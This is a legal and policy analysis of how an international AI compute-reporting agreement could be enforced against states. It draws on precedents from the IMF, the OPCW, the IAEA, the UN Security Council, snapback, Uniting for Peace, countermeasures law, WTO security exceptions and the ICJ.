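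Penalties that do little harm to a state have a weaker record. Economists and the IMF had disputed Argentina's inflation figures since 2007. The IMF found a breach in July 2011 and issued its first declaration of censure in February 2013. The censure itself took away none of Argentina's rights. Tougher measures, such as the loss of voting rights, would follow only if Argentina continued to fall short, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013). Argentina had repaid its IMF debt in 2006 and was not seeking a new loan, so the threat was distant. Its economy minister called the decision a "double standard", as Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* (2013) reported.

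The September 2013 deadline passed, and the IMF replaced it with a series of targets running to February 2015 (IMF 2013). The censure had some effect, since the IMF acknowledged material progress in 2015. But the problem persisted until Mauricio Macri became president that December and replaced the heads of the statistics office (MercoPress 2016). The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016 and credited the new administration (IMF 2016). An AI agreement's body could expect the same difficulty with a government that wants its figures to stay wrong.

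Syria had even less to lose from its penalty, since it could still attend OPCW meetings and submit documents (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). AP (2026) reported that Assad's government declared 26 chemical weapons locations in 2013 and that the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. Inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, when 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration were still open. Its members had decided in November 2025 to reward cooperation before Syria met every condition, but *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025) ruled out treating that decision as a precedent.

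Syria is an extreme comparison because its government was using the weapons it had hidden. But a government with a secret training project would value its vote in an AI agreement body no more than Syria valued its vote.

The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined aid with trade restrictions in dealing with Russia. In May 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop producing CFCs, the main such chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. That December the other members supported financial aid, with payment depending on progress and on answers to outstanding questions about Russian data. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objection. The treaty's ban on trade with non-parties gave members a further reason to stay in. Foreign money paid for factory closures, and Russia ended production in 2000. An AI agreement could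 likewise pay for a chip registry and release the money as the country submitted its declarations. This would help a poor country with an undeveloped reporting system, but a government with billions to spend on data centres would not need the money.

### Help or punishment?

These cases bear on an old dispute about why states break treaties. *On Compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states generally mean to keep their agreements, because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests and because following a settled rule takes less effort than recalculating its value each day. It therefore attributes most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that governments need to change their economies. If so, penalties address the wrong problem. They also burden the states that impose them, and states rarely agree to use them.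 Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and persuasion.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because states promised only what was easy. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires almost no change will have excellent compliance without penalties. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

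The reasoning is easiest to see in a simplified calculation. A state that considers only costs and benefits will comply if

*G* ≤ *p* × *C*

where *G* is its gain from cheating, *p* is the chance that others catch it, and *C* is the cost they then impose. Deeper obligations raise *G*. If inspectors would find a hidden cluster one time in four, the penalty must cost the state at least four times what the cluster is worth to it.

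CITES officially favours help, through a "supportive and non-adversarial approach" (CITES, 2023). But the eight states that filed within 60 days had missed three years of reports beforehand. They could evidently do the work once trade depended on it, although reminders from the secretariat may have helped too. Greece did lack a proper system, as Chayes and Chayes would predict, and built one while under a penalty. States often lack capacity because they give the work low priority, and a penalty can change that. The threat has achieved nothing with Somalia, which has not produced the reports and has had little functioning government to write them. Argentina and Syria fit the view of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because each government gained from false figures and faced only minor consequences.

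For AI, the better explanation depends on what a state has to report. Declaring chips would be a shallow obligation for many importing countries, since suppliers' records already show roughly what they bought. Failures to declare chips properly would mostly be honest or come from unclear rules about which chips count, so the agreement's body should offer help first. Announcing a training run before it starts is a deeper obligation, because it warns a rival of something the rival could not otherwise see. Some governments would gain a great deal by breaking this obligation, and technical advice would not change that incentive.

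High compliance in the first years would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement worked. A better test would be whether declarations revealed anything other members did not already know. The agreement's body could offer a state help until a fixed deadline, then withdraw a benefit the state valued. The agreement would have to provide a benefit more valuable than a committee seat, as Kyoto did with carbon trading.

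### When a state leaves

A state can also escape the procedure by withdrawing. By 2011, Canada was far above its Kyoto emissions target. It gave the required year's notice that December, and its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of the period in which it had to meet the target. The enforcement branch therefore never ruled on the shortfall.

A request for inspection can prompt a state to leave an agreement, as North Korea's case shows. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, and the following month North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and had only that one day left to wait. A well-drafted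 withdrawal clause would restart the full notice period after a suspension.

Notice periods for withdrawal vary widely. Withdrawal from CITES takes effect twelve months after notice, while withdrawal from the IMF takes effect on the day the notice arrives. A long period gives other states time to negotiate, but in twelve months the withdrawing state could complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. An AI agreement should therefore require a final declaration and an inspection in the first weeks after notice, when negotiation could still prevent such runs.

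A state can still have some duties after it leaves an agreement. Under the general law of treaties, it remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and the Security Council affirmed this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2009. Nuclear suppliers can also sell material on condition that inspections continue after the buyer leaves the treaty. AI chip contracts could similarly require reports for as long as the chips operate. A departing government might ignore the condition, but it would then be breaking a promise that still applied, and its suppliers would have a clear reason to stop sales.

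Expulsion would be a poor penalty because, like withdrawal, it would release the state from its duty to report. OPCW members cannot expel a member state, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* (2021). Syria still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors after it lost its vote, and the government that replaced Assad's inherited those duties.

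## What happens when a case goes to the UN Security Council?

Once the agreement body has used up its own penalties, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects to two-year terms. Unlike a treaty body, it can order all 193 UN members to stop trading with a state, and it can impose duties on a state that never joined the treaty. But the Council does not have to use these powers, or even discuss a case that a treaty body refers to it.

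### The nuclear model for referral

The IAEA's procedure is the obvious model for an AI agreement. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach at once, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material that the agency or its members supplied.

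The IAEA Board decides by a majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, and no state has a veto. In 2011, 17 votes, fewer than half the Board, were enough to refer Syria to the Security Council because only six governments voted against.

Under the inspection agreement that Iran and most other countries have signed, the Board can go to the Council when the agency is unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, even if no diversion has been proved. An AI agreement would need the same rule, since a refusal to cooperate is much easier to prove than a hidden training run.

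The IAEA Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board chooses when. It found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and referred the case in February 2006 (MyJoyOnline). It made a second finding on 12 June 2025, left the timing of the report open, and voted to refer Iran only on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives June 2026 for the second finding, but Al-Monitor (2026) places it before the war with the United States, which began in February 2026.) An AI treaty could remove this discretion by requiring referral to the Council 30 days after a finding unless the state had filed the missing declarations.

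A referral is not always hostile. VCDNP (2022), a think tank in Vienna, counted six cases of nuclear non-compliance up to that year. In two of them, Romania and Libya, the government had come forward itself, and the Council received the report for information only.

### What makes a Council decision binding

Under Article 25 of the Charter of the United Nations, member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Much of what the Council adopts is only a recommendation, which they may ignore. To impose sanctions it has to act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which works in steps:

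1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, such as a ban on trade, transport or communications.
3. Under Article 42, it can authorise military action if it considers those measures inadequate.

The Council need not use the exact words of Article 39 to impose binding sanctions. Its first sanctions resolution on North Korea, in October 2006, declared a clear threat to international peace and security. Its first on Iran, two months later, cited Article 41 but mentioned only the risk of proliferation, and governments still treated it as binding. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that the Council can also bind states outside Chapter VII, but trade embargoes fall under Article 41.

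Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Security Council's voting rules. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto. In January 2020, the Council adopted a resolution on aid to Syria although four of the five permanent members abstained. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, published by The Procedure of the UN Security Council, discusses this rare case. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no state can veto them.

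### Could a missing compute report be a threat to the peace?

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council can apply the phrase to any situation if at least nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which involved neither weapons nor a hostile government.

The closest precedent for withheld cooperation is Libya. In January 1992 the Council asked Libya to cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners, one of them over Lockerbie in Scotland. In March it determined that Libya's continued failure to respond fully was itself a threat to the peace, and it banned flights and arms sales. The Council can therefore legally treat a failure to cooperate as a threat to the peace. But 270 people had died at Lockerbie and investigators had named suspects, whereas a state's failure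 to declare its chips would come before any harm, and harm might never follow.

The nuclear cases also had an advantage that AI lacks. Council members declared in January 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace, and the Council repeated this in a binding resolution in 2004. When the IAEA later reported undeclared uranium, nobody had to argue first that secret enrichment was dangerous. Undeclared AI chips, by contrast, might be used to train a dangerous model or to run a bank's fraud checks. Even wide support for recognising a new danger may not be enough. In December 2021, twelve members voted to make climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict, but Russia vetoed the draft.

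A late or incomplete report would therefore almost certainly fail the test. The case would be stronger if a state had refused both inspectors and a confidential check while sales records showed tens of thousands of undeclared chips. Even then, the accused state's allies could argue that nobody had shown what the chips were for.

The parties could settle much of this argument early by getting the Council to declare, when the agreement comes into force, that undeclared training runs above the compute threshold threaten the peace. No state would be accused of anything at that point, so fewer governments would have reason to object. The declaration would still need American and Chinese consent, and President Trump's opposition in November 2026 to global rules on AI makes that unlikely for now.

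The Council could also impose reporting duties on non-parties, and it has required more than a treaty does before. It ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit. But it does not always use this power. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests and called on both countries to stop their programmes, but it did not invoke Chapter VII, and both kept their weapons.

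### Why an accused permanent member can still vote

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. The rule is meant to prevent any member from being "party, judge and jury at the same time", according to *In Hindsight* (2014) by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

The rule covers only decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one provision on settlement through regional bodies. As Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* points out, it does not extend to the coercive measures in Chapter VII. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945, they accepted a limit on their veto only where the Council could not force them to do anything.

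If the United States stopped reporting its training runs, other members could ask the Council to investigate under Chapter VI, and the United States would have to abstain from the vote. The other permanent members could still veto the investigation. If it went ahead, it would end in a recommendation.

Members do not reliably observe even this narrow duty. In November 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegation that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Russia made the complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention, and there is a strong legal argument that votes on such complaints fall under Chapter VI. Both countries were parties to the dispute, yet Russia voted for the investigation and the United States voted against it. The draft received only two votes in favour, so it would have failed even if both had abstained as the rule requires.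 An AI treaty could send disputes about reports to the Council under Chapter VI, but this would add little because the agreement body could already request an inspection itself.

### Iran, North Korea and Syria

The three best-known nuclear referrals each began with evidence that a government had hidden something, followed by its refusal to let inspectors settle the question.

| | Iran | North Korea | Syria |
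|---|---|---|---|
| Case becomes public | August 2002 | February 1993 | April 2008 |
| Non-compliance finding | September 2005 | April 1993 | June 2011 |
| Referral | February 2006 | April 1993 | June 2011 |
| First Council sanctions | December 2006 | October 2006 | None over the nuclear case |
| Time from disclosure to sanctions | 52 months | 164 months | – |

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and an undeclared heavy-water facility at Arak. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's Board still waited almost two years before finding Iran non-compliant, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated and Iran temporarily suspended enrichment. Twelve governments abstained from the Board's decision.

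Russia and China then voted to refer Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the case moved faster. In July the Council gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment. In December it unanimously imposed sanctions, and added more until 2010. The sanctions ended under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection.

The referral of September 2026 passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, but this time Russia and China voted against it, so the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused inspectors access to them and stopped updating its reports on nuclear material. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible", and its president has offered verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The IAEA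 still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to its report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The two Iranian referrals were made under the same article of the same statute, twenty years apart. Much else had changed, including the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and two rounds of war, so the comparison is imperfect. But the votes of Russia and China largely explain why the two referrals had different prospects in the Council.

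North Korea's case reached the Council much sooner. The Board made its finding and its referral together on 1 April 1993, less than two months after the IAEA asked for a special inspection. By then North Korea had given notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May the Council only called on it to reconsider and to admit inspectors, and China abstained. The United States then negotiated a freeze of North Korea's known nuclear programme, which broke down in 2002. The Board referred North Korea again in February 2003, after the country's final withdrawal from the treaty, but the Council adopted no resolution in response.

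The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear weapon. It had not done so before the test, even though information had been missing for thirteen years. This is a bad sign for an AI agreement, because a government could train a dangerous model in secret and use it without any single event, like a nuclear test, that other states would have to respond to.

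The Council kept adding sanctions on North Korea until 2017, and from 2009 a panel of independent experts reported on who was evading them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Britain's UN ambassador has since accused Russia of taking North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The sanctions remain in force, but the UN no longer has experts to investigate breaches. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team.

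Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor in September 2007, and in April 2008 the United States published intelligence that it had been a nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria then refused to let them return. Three years later the IAEA Board concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and referred the case to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral. The Council discussed the case in private that July and took no action.

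The Council also failed to penalize Syria over its chemical weapons. In September 2013 it decided unanimously that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not give the weapons up. But imposing them required a new resolution, and Russia and China vetoed the draft in February 2017. An AI agreement that only promised "serious consequences" for missing reports would have the same weakness.

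### Four years of procedure at the speed of AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The 52 months between the disclosure of Iran's sites and the first sanctions would cover

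52 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 14 doublings,

or growth by a factor of about 16,000. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last four more months, let alone four more years. A measure based on hardware gives a less dramatic result but the same problem. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish 13 training runs of 10^27 FLOP in 52 months.

Most of the delay in Iran's case came before the Board referred it to the Council. The Council then took ten and a half months to impose sanctions, or about three doublings. North Korea's case was referred in two months, so an AI agreement with strict deadlines could remove much of the delay before referral, but it could not make the Council act afterwards.

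### Snapback

Snapback was an attempt to solve that problem for one country. The Council created it in resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran deal and passed unanimously in July 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Any participant in the deal could start the procedure by telling the Council that it considered Iran to be in "significant non-performance" (United Nations, 2025). The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the sanctions returned.

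Snapback reverses the effect of the veto. Normally one permanent member can stop the Council from imposing sanctions, but under snapback one permanent member could stop it from keeping them lifted. Iran's supporters needed nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members to keep the sanctions lifted, while its opponents could restore them with one notification and one veto.

The first dispute over the mechanism was about who could use it. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the US argued that it still had the right to do so because the resolution named it as a participant. Almost every other Council member disagreed, and the attempt failed.

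Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution therefore failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal by six months lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the right to trigger them would have expired.

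Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia, China and Iran hold that the snapback notification was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. The European governments hold that it was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report (2025). Neither side has changed its position, and Iran repeated its own in a letter of 2 December 2026 (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

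The dispute has left the sanctions on Iran legally in force for most governments, but the UN has hardly any means of implementing them. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the Council has to appoint its sanctions experts by consensus. This allowed Russia and China to keep the panel empty for a year. They rejected eight candidates in April 2026, and in September the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair, according to The National. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. The United States now wants a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

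### Would permanent members accept snapback for AI?

Unlike the snapback mechanism for Iran, an AI agreement would have no earlier sanctions to restore, so the Council would have to write them in advance. It could adopt a list of measures, such as a ban on selling AI chips and renting out cloud computing, and suspend them for every state that met its reporting duties. If the Council was notified that a state had not met those duties, the measures would take effect against that state within 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

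The United States and China would not accept this arrangement for themselves, because they would in effect give up their veto over measures against them. Any other permanent member could trigger the measures and then veto the resolution needed to keep them suspended. Even MIRI's draft leaves both countries a veto.

The five permanent members might accept a snapback mechanism for sanctions on other countries, as they did in 2015 with one that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reportedly helped devise. But that mechanism applied only to Iran, which received sanctions relief in return, and it lasted only ten years. A general AI version would apply to each power's partners. The United States could use it against Malaysia over an undeclared Chinese training run, and China could use it against an American ally. Russia and China are also likely to remember that snapback restored sanctions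 over their objections in 2025.

It might reassure them if the agreement body had to find a state non-compliant before anyone could give notice. A government could then not act on its own suspicion, as Iran's accusers could. But if the body decided by consensus, any member could veto the finding, unless a missed deadline automatically counted as a breach.

The drafters should also state whether a country that has left or broken the agreement can still trigger the snapback mechanism. The agreement body should do the monitoring with its own staff and budget. If monitoring depended on a Council committee, one permanent member could formally accept snapback and later block the appointment of monitors.

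### The General Assembly

When a veto blocks the Council, governments can take the case to the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote and none has a veto. The Charter allows the Assembly to discuss almost anything and to make recommendations, although in principle it should not make them on a dispute the Council is actively handling. These recommendations do not bind states. The Assembly also cannot suspend a country from the UN on its own, because suspension requires a Council recommendation, which a permanent member can veto.

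The General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures if a veto prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the request.

In May 1951, during the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended something very like a chip embargo when it called on all states to stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet bloc did not. The recommendation helped governments that already wanted to restrict trade act together, but it did not stop China's most important suppliers. An Assembly vote on AI chips would probably work similarly. It could help if the main suppliers were willing to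 act but wanted political cover, and would do little if one of them backed the target state.

Support for a chip embargo might be hard to find, because most UN members buy chips rather than make them and might hesitate to endorse a measure that could later be used against them. Even a large majority does not guarantee compliance. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

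Since 2022 the Assembly has also met within ten working days of every veto to debate it. After the veto of the Iran panel, it met on 1 October 2026. In its statement to that debate, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, the UK insists that the sanctions bind every member state but accepts that the panel will no longer operate. The debate puts some pressure on a permanent member by making it explain its veto in public, but in this case not enough to change its vote.

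### What the Council could do to each kind of state

If a country imports its chips and has no powerful protector, the Council could impose an embargo under Article 41. Unlike an embargo by suppliers alone, it would bind every UN member, including a supplier outside the agreement that hoped to take over the lost sales. The embargo would need nine votes. The vote of September 2025 gives some reason to expect them, since six of the ten elected members, including Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia, joined the Western powers in refusing to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. The Council's best first step would be to set a short deadline, as it did for Iran in July 2006, so that a state that depends on the next shipment could end the case by filing its reports.

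If the country has a protector on the Council, the outcome depends on what the protector wants in return for allowing sanctions. Russia voted for the Iran sanctions of December 2006 after the drafters exempted equipment for the reactor it was building at Bushehr. A similar exemption could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. China might allow sanctions on a neighbour that withheld reports if they exempted data centres that Chinese companies rented there, but those would probably be the data centres that other states most wanted to know about. If China offered no deal, the case would end without sanctions, as Syria's did.

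The United States and China can each veto any sanctions against themselves, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. A referral could at most secure a public hearing. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, so in June 2026 the Council was able to vote 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran over Russian and Chinese objections, as the United Nations reported. Nine members could also vote to hold a meeting on a report that the United States or China had hidden a training run. Other governments would then have an official record on which to base their own measures.

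## What may states do on their own, and do sanctions work?

Governments that cannot get a decision from the Security Council can still act alone or in groups, and much of what they might do needs no special justification. A state can recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or stop selling a product, and the target has no legal complaint unless a treaty forbids the act. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. No general rule of international law obliges one country to sell AI chips to another. The law is more restrictive when a government wants to respond by breaking one of its own commitments, whether in the compute agreement, a trade treaty or an unrelated deal.

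### Suspending the agreement

Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows states to suspend a treaty after a "material breach" by another party. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In an agreement whose purpose is to exchange information, a refusal to declare chips would qualify, but one late report probably would not.

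If all the other parties agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state alone or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state without the others' agreement. If the treaty is one in which a breach by one state radically changes every party's position, any other party can suspend its own obligations towards all the others.

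For a reporting agreement, suspending only the defaulter's access suits members better than suspending the whole agreement. They could stop sending their declarations to the defaulter, which would otherwise keep receiving them without reporting anything itself. If they suspended the whole agreement, they would also lose the reports of states that were complying. Withholding declarations hurts only a government that wants to read other countries' reports, however. The United States and China would miss them, but a small importer with no rival to watch might not.

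The default procedure is slow. A state must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If any party objects, including the defaulter, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months any of them can start conciliation. However, Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so the drafters could provide that a state stops receiving other members' data on the day it misses a deadline.

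### Countermeasures and their limits

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because the other state broke an obligation first. For example, a state might cancel landing rights guaranteed by an aviation treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. International courts and tribunals regularly rely on the Articles, although they are not a treaty.

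The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, give notice of its planned measures and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice for urgent steps such as a temporary asset freeze, since a warning would let the target move its money. It may not use force, and it must act to secure compliance, not to punish. Its measures should be reversible where possible and must end once the target has remedied the breach.

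A state that retaliates also risks breaching its own obligations if the target turns out to have broken none. That risk is small when a report is missing, but considerable when the accusation depends on a satellite image or an intelligence source.

Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, though they need not copy the original breach. In a dispute arbitrated in 1978, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States had responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators found this response not clearly disproportionate, because the dispute involved a principle of aviation policy as well as Pan Am's losses. The International Court of Justice was stricter in a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned the project,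 and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The Court held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

By these standards, an injured state could probably suspend a technology agreement with a government that had hidden 50,000 chips. It would have more trouble defending a freeze on that government's central bank reserves, and could hardly defend such a freeze if the government had only filed a report late.

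### Which states may take them?

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Under a treaty between two countries, the injured state is the other party. Under a treaty with many parties, it is any state that the breach specially affects, or every party if each one's performance depends on everyone else's. The UN commentary on the Articles gives disarmament treaties as an example of the latter. All the parties may then respond individually, even if none has suffered measurable damage.

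It is unclear whether a reporting duty has this character. If China hid a large training run, the United States would be reporting its own runs to a rival that did not reciprocate, which is rather like disarming alone. If Brazil failed to report its chip count, few governments would have reason to act differently. The drafters could settle the matter by stating that each party reports on condition that the others do, and that an unexcused refusal injures them all. Such special rules take precedence over the Articles.

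Without such a clause, most members could demand that the state resume reporting, but their right to take countermeasures would be in doubt. Some governments have acted as if they had that right. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request. In 1998 several European countries banned Yugoslav flights because of the crisis in Kosovo. Britain at first planned to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement required, then stopped the flights at once, saying that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to notice. The Commission thought there were too few such cases, involving too few countries, to establish a rule, so it left the question open.

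Later writers have not settled whether indirectly injured states may take countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) found insufficient evidence that they have this right, although support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Third-party countermeasures*, a law article from 2025, reports little progress towards an accepted rule despite the increase in sanctions. According to Chatham House, however, other states may, within limits, assist the injured state with its own countermeasures.

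The European Union avoided the question when it dealt with Russia's central bank reserves. On 12 December 2025 it blocked their transfer indefinitely by regulation. The regulation's justification is that the EU would face serious economic difficulties if Russia had the money to continue its war, according to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* (2026). The bank challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court in February 2026, citing the immunity of states and their central banks.

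Missing compute reports would hardly support the same economic argument, but the form of the measure is easier to copy. The earlier freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months. The new one rests on different legal provisions and would stay in place if a renewal failed (Gergondet 2026, *EU Fast-Tracks New Russia And Belarus Sanctions*). A coalition restricting trade with a state that withheld reports could likewise keep its measures until the reports arrived, without having to agree on them again every six months.

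### Trade restrictions and the WTO

Most countries that buy or sell AI chips belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members from banning exports or treating one member worse than another. A government that banned chip exports to a single country would therefore need an exception.

The most obvious legal basis for trade restrictions is the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so an embargo ordered by the Security Council would raise no difficulty.

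The United States has long maintained that each government judges for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory held that the panel itself could decide whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and accepted Russia's defence. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no emergency of the kind the exception requires.

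A ban on chip sales to a state suspected of hiding a military cluster would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, since the chips might supply armed forces. A ban imposed because a civilian registry was incomplete would be unlikely to pass. Members could not easily rely instead on the general exception for measures that secure compliance with laws. Mexico invoked that exception to defend a tax on soft drinks, saying the tax was meant to make the United States honour the North American trade agreement. A WTO panel and then the Appellate Body ruled that the exception covers the enforcement of domestic law, not of another country's treaty obligations.

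In practice, the WTO would be unlikely to stop a determined government. Its Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a state that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Even a final ruling only allows the winner to retaliate with trade restrictions. The legal weakness matters more to smaller exporting countries, which depend on WTO rules and may hesitate to join a ban that breaks them. The parties to an AI agreement could help them by promising not to challenge, at the WTO, any trade restriction that the agreement authorises, though this promise would not bind states outside the agreement.

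### Taking the case to the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states, but only if both consent. They can consent for a single case, in a treaty clause covering disputes about that treaty, or through a general declaration. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with such a declaration in force. An AI agreement would need its own clause, which the United States and China would probably refuse or exempt themselves from.

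The International Court of Justice can act quickly. In November 1979 the United States brought a case over the diplomats held hostage in Tehran. The Court ordered their release 16 days later and gave judgment within six months. Iran ignored both decisions. It freed the hostages in January 1981 under a deal that released billions of dollars of Iranian assets that the United States had frozen at the start of the crisis.

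If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the other party can ask the Security Council to enforce it under Article 94 of the UN Charter, but the Council has no duty to act and any permanent member can veto enforcement. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. That October the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

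A judgment would still be useful to governments planning countermeasures, because it would remove the risk that they had misjudged the breach, but they would not have to wait for one. They would have to suspend countermeasures only if the breach had ended and the case was before a tribunal with binding powers, so a state could not block countermeasures by going to court while it continued to withhold its reports.

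### What can be done to a non-party?

A state that has not joined the agreement breaks no rule by keeping its chip count secret, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. This could change if states generally reported their chip counts and believed the law required it, since reporting would then be customary law, but that is a long way off because the agreement does not yet exist.

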